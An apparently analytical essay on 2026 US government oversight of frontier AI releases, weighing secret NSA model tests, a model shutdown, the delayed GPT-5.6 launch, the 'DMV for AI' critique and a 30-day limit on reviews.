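Secrecy is the most convincing complaint about what the US government did in 2026. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune that the country had an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". Companies had no published criteria to meet and no appeal, so an official could favour one firm over another and no one could prove it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes a similar criticism and argues that only legislation would bind the next administration as well as this one.

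The government plans to use classified tests, run by the National Security Agency, to decide which models its framework covers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Keeping the questions secret is sensible, since a published test of hacking ability might help attackers. But the government could still publish what the tests measure, who reviews the results and how a company can appeal.

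David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objects that a regulator would be slow and protect the largest companies. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, quotes him calling the idea a "DMV for AI" in which models would queue for tests while China moved ahead. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

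The record of California's actual DMV partly supports each of them. Cruise took almost three years to get from driverless testing to unrestricted service, long enough for several generations of language models. Yet the DMV stopped the cars in 22 days, and the wait for GPT-5.6's public launch was only 13. Requiring advance approval for every model could well produce Sacks's queue, but a power to stop hosted models after launch wouldn't.

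The charge that regulation protects incumbents is harder to judge. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up would avoid the costs, which weakens Sacks's argument, but the agency would have no power over a dangerous model from a small company. Incumbents could still gain by helping to write the standard. If a company drafts a bill setting out when the government may stop its models, legislators should ask which of its past models the bill would have stopped.

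Officials may also know too little. Amodei himself accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that most of the institutions OpenAI's plan depends on don't exist yet. This lack of knowledge is a stronger argument against requiring officials' approval than against giving them the power to halt a deployment. The DMV didn't have to understand Cruise's software to see that a car had dragged a woman along the road and that nobody had told the DMV about it. Ignorance can still cause false alarms. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do what alarmed the government about Fable, officials with more expertise might have dropped the matter quickly.

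OpenAI's main objection to the GPT-5.6 arrangement was that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including "cyber defenders". McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, quotes the company as saying that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Nobody published the list of approved companies, so outsiders can't tell how many defenders were on it. The 13-day delay probably did little harm to most of those left off the list, but it might have seriously harmed a hospital that was under attack at the time.

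A time limit would reduce that problem, and the June order's 30-day maximum is a reasonable start. It reverses the telephone company's rule that a launch stays on hold until the reviewers reply. That rule works in a company whose board can replace a reviewer who never answers, but a developer can't replace a government agency. An agency that wants more than 30 days should therefore have to justify the delay to a court. The agency would also need enough testers to finish in time, or models would reach the public without being examined.
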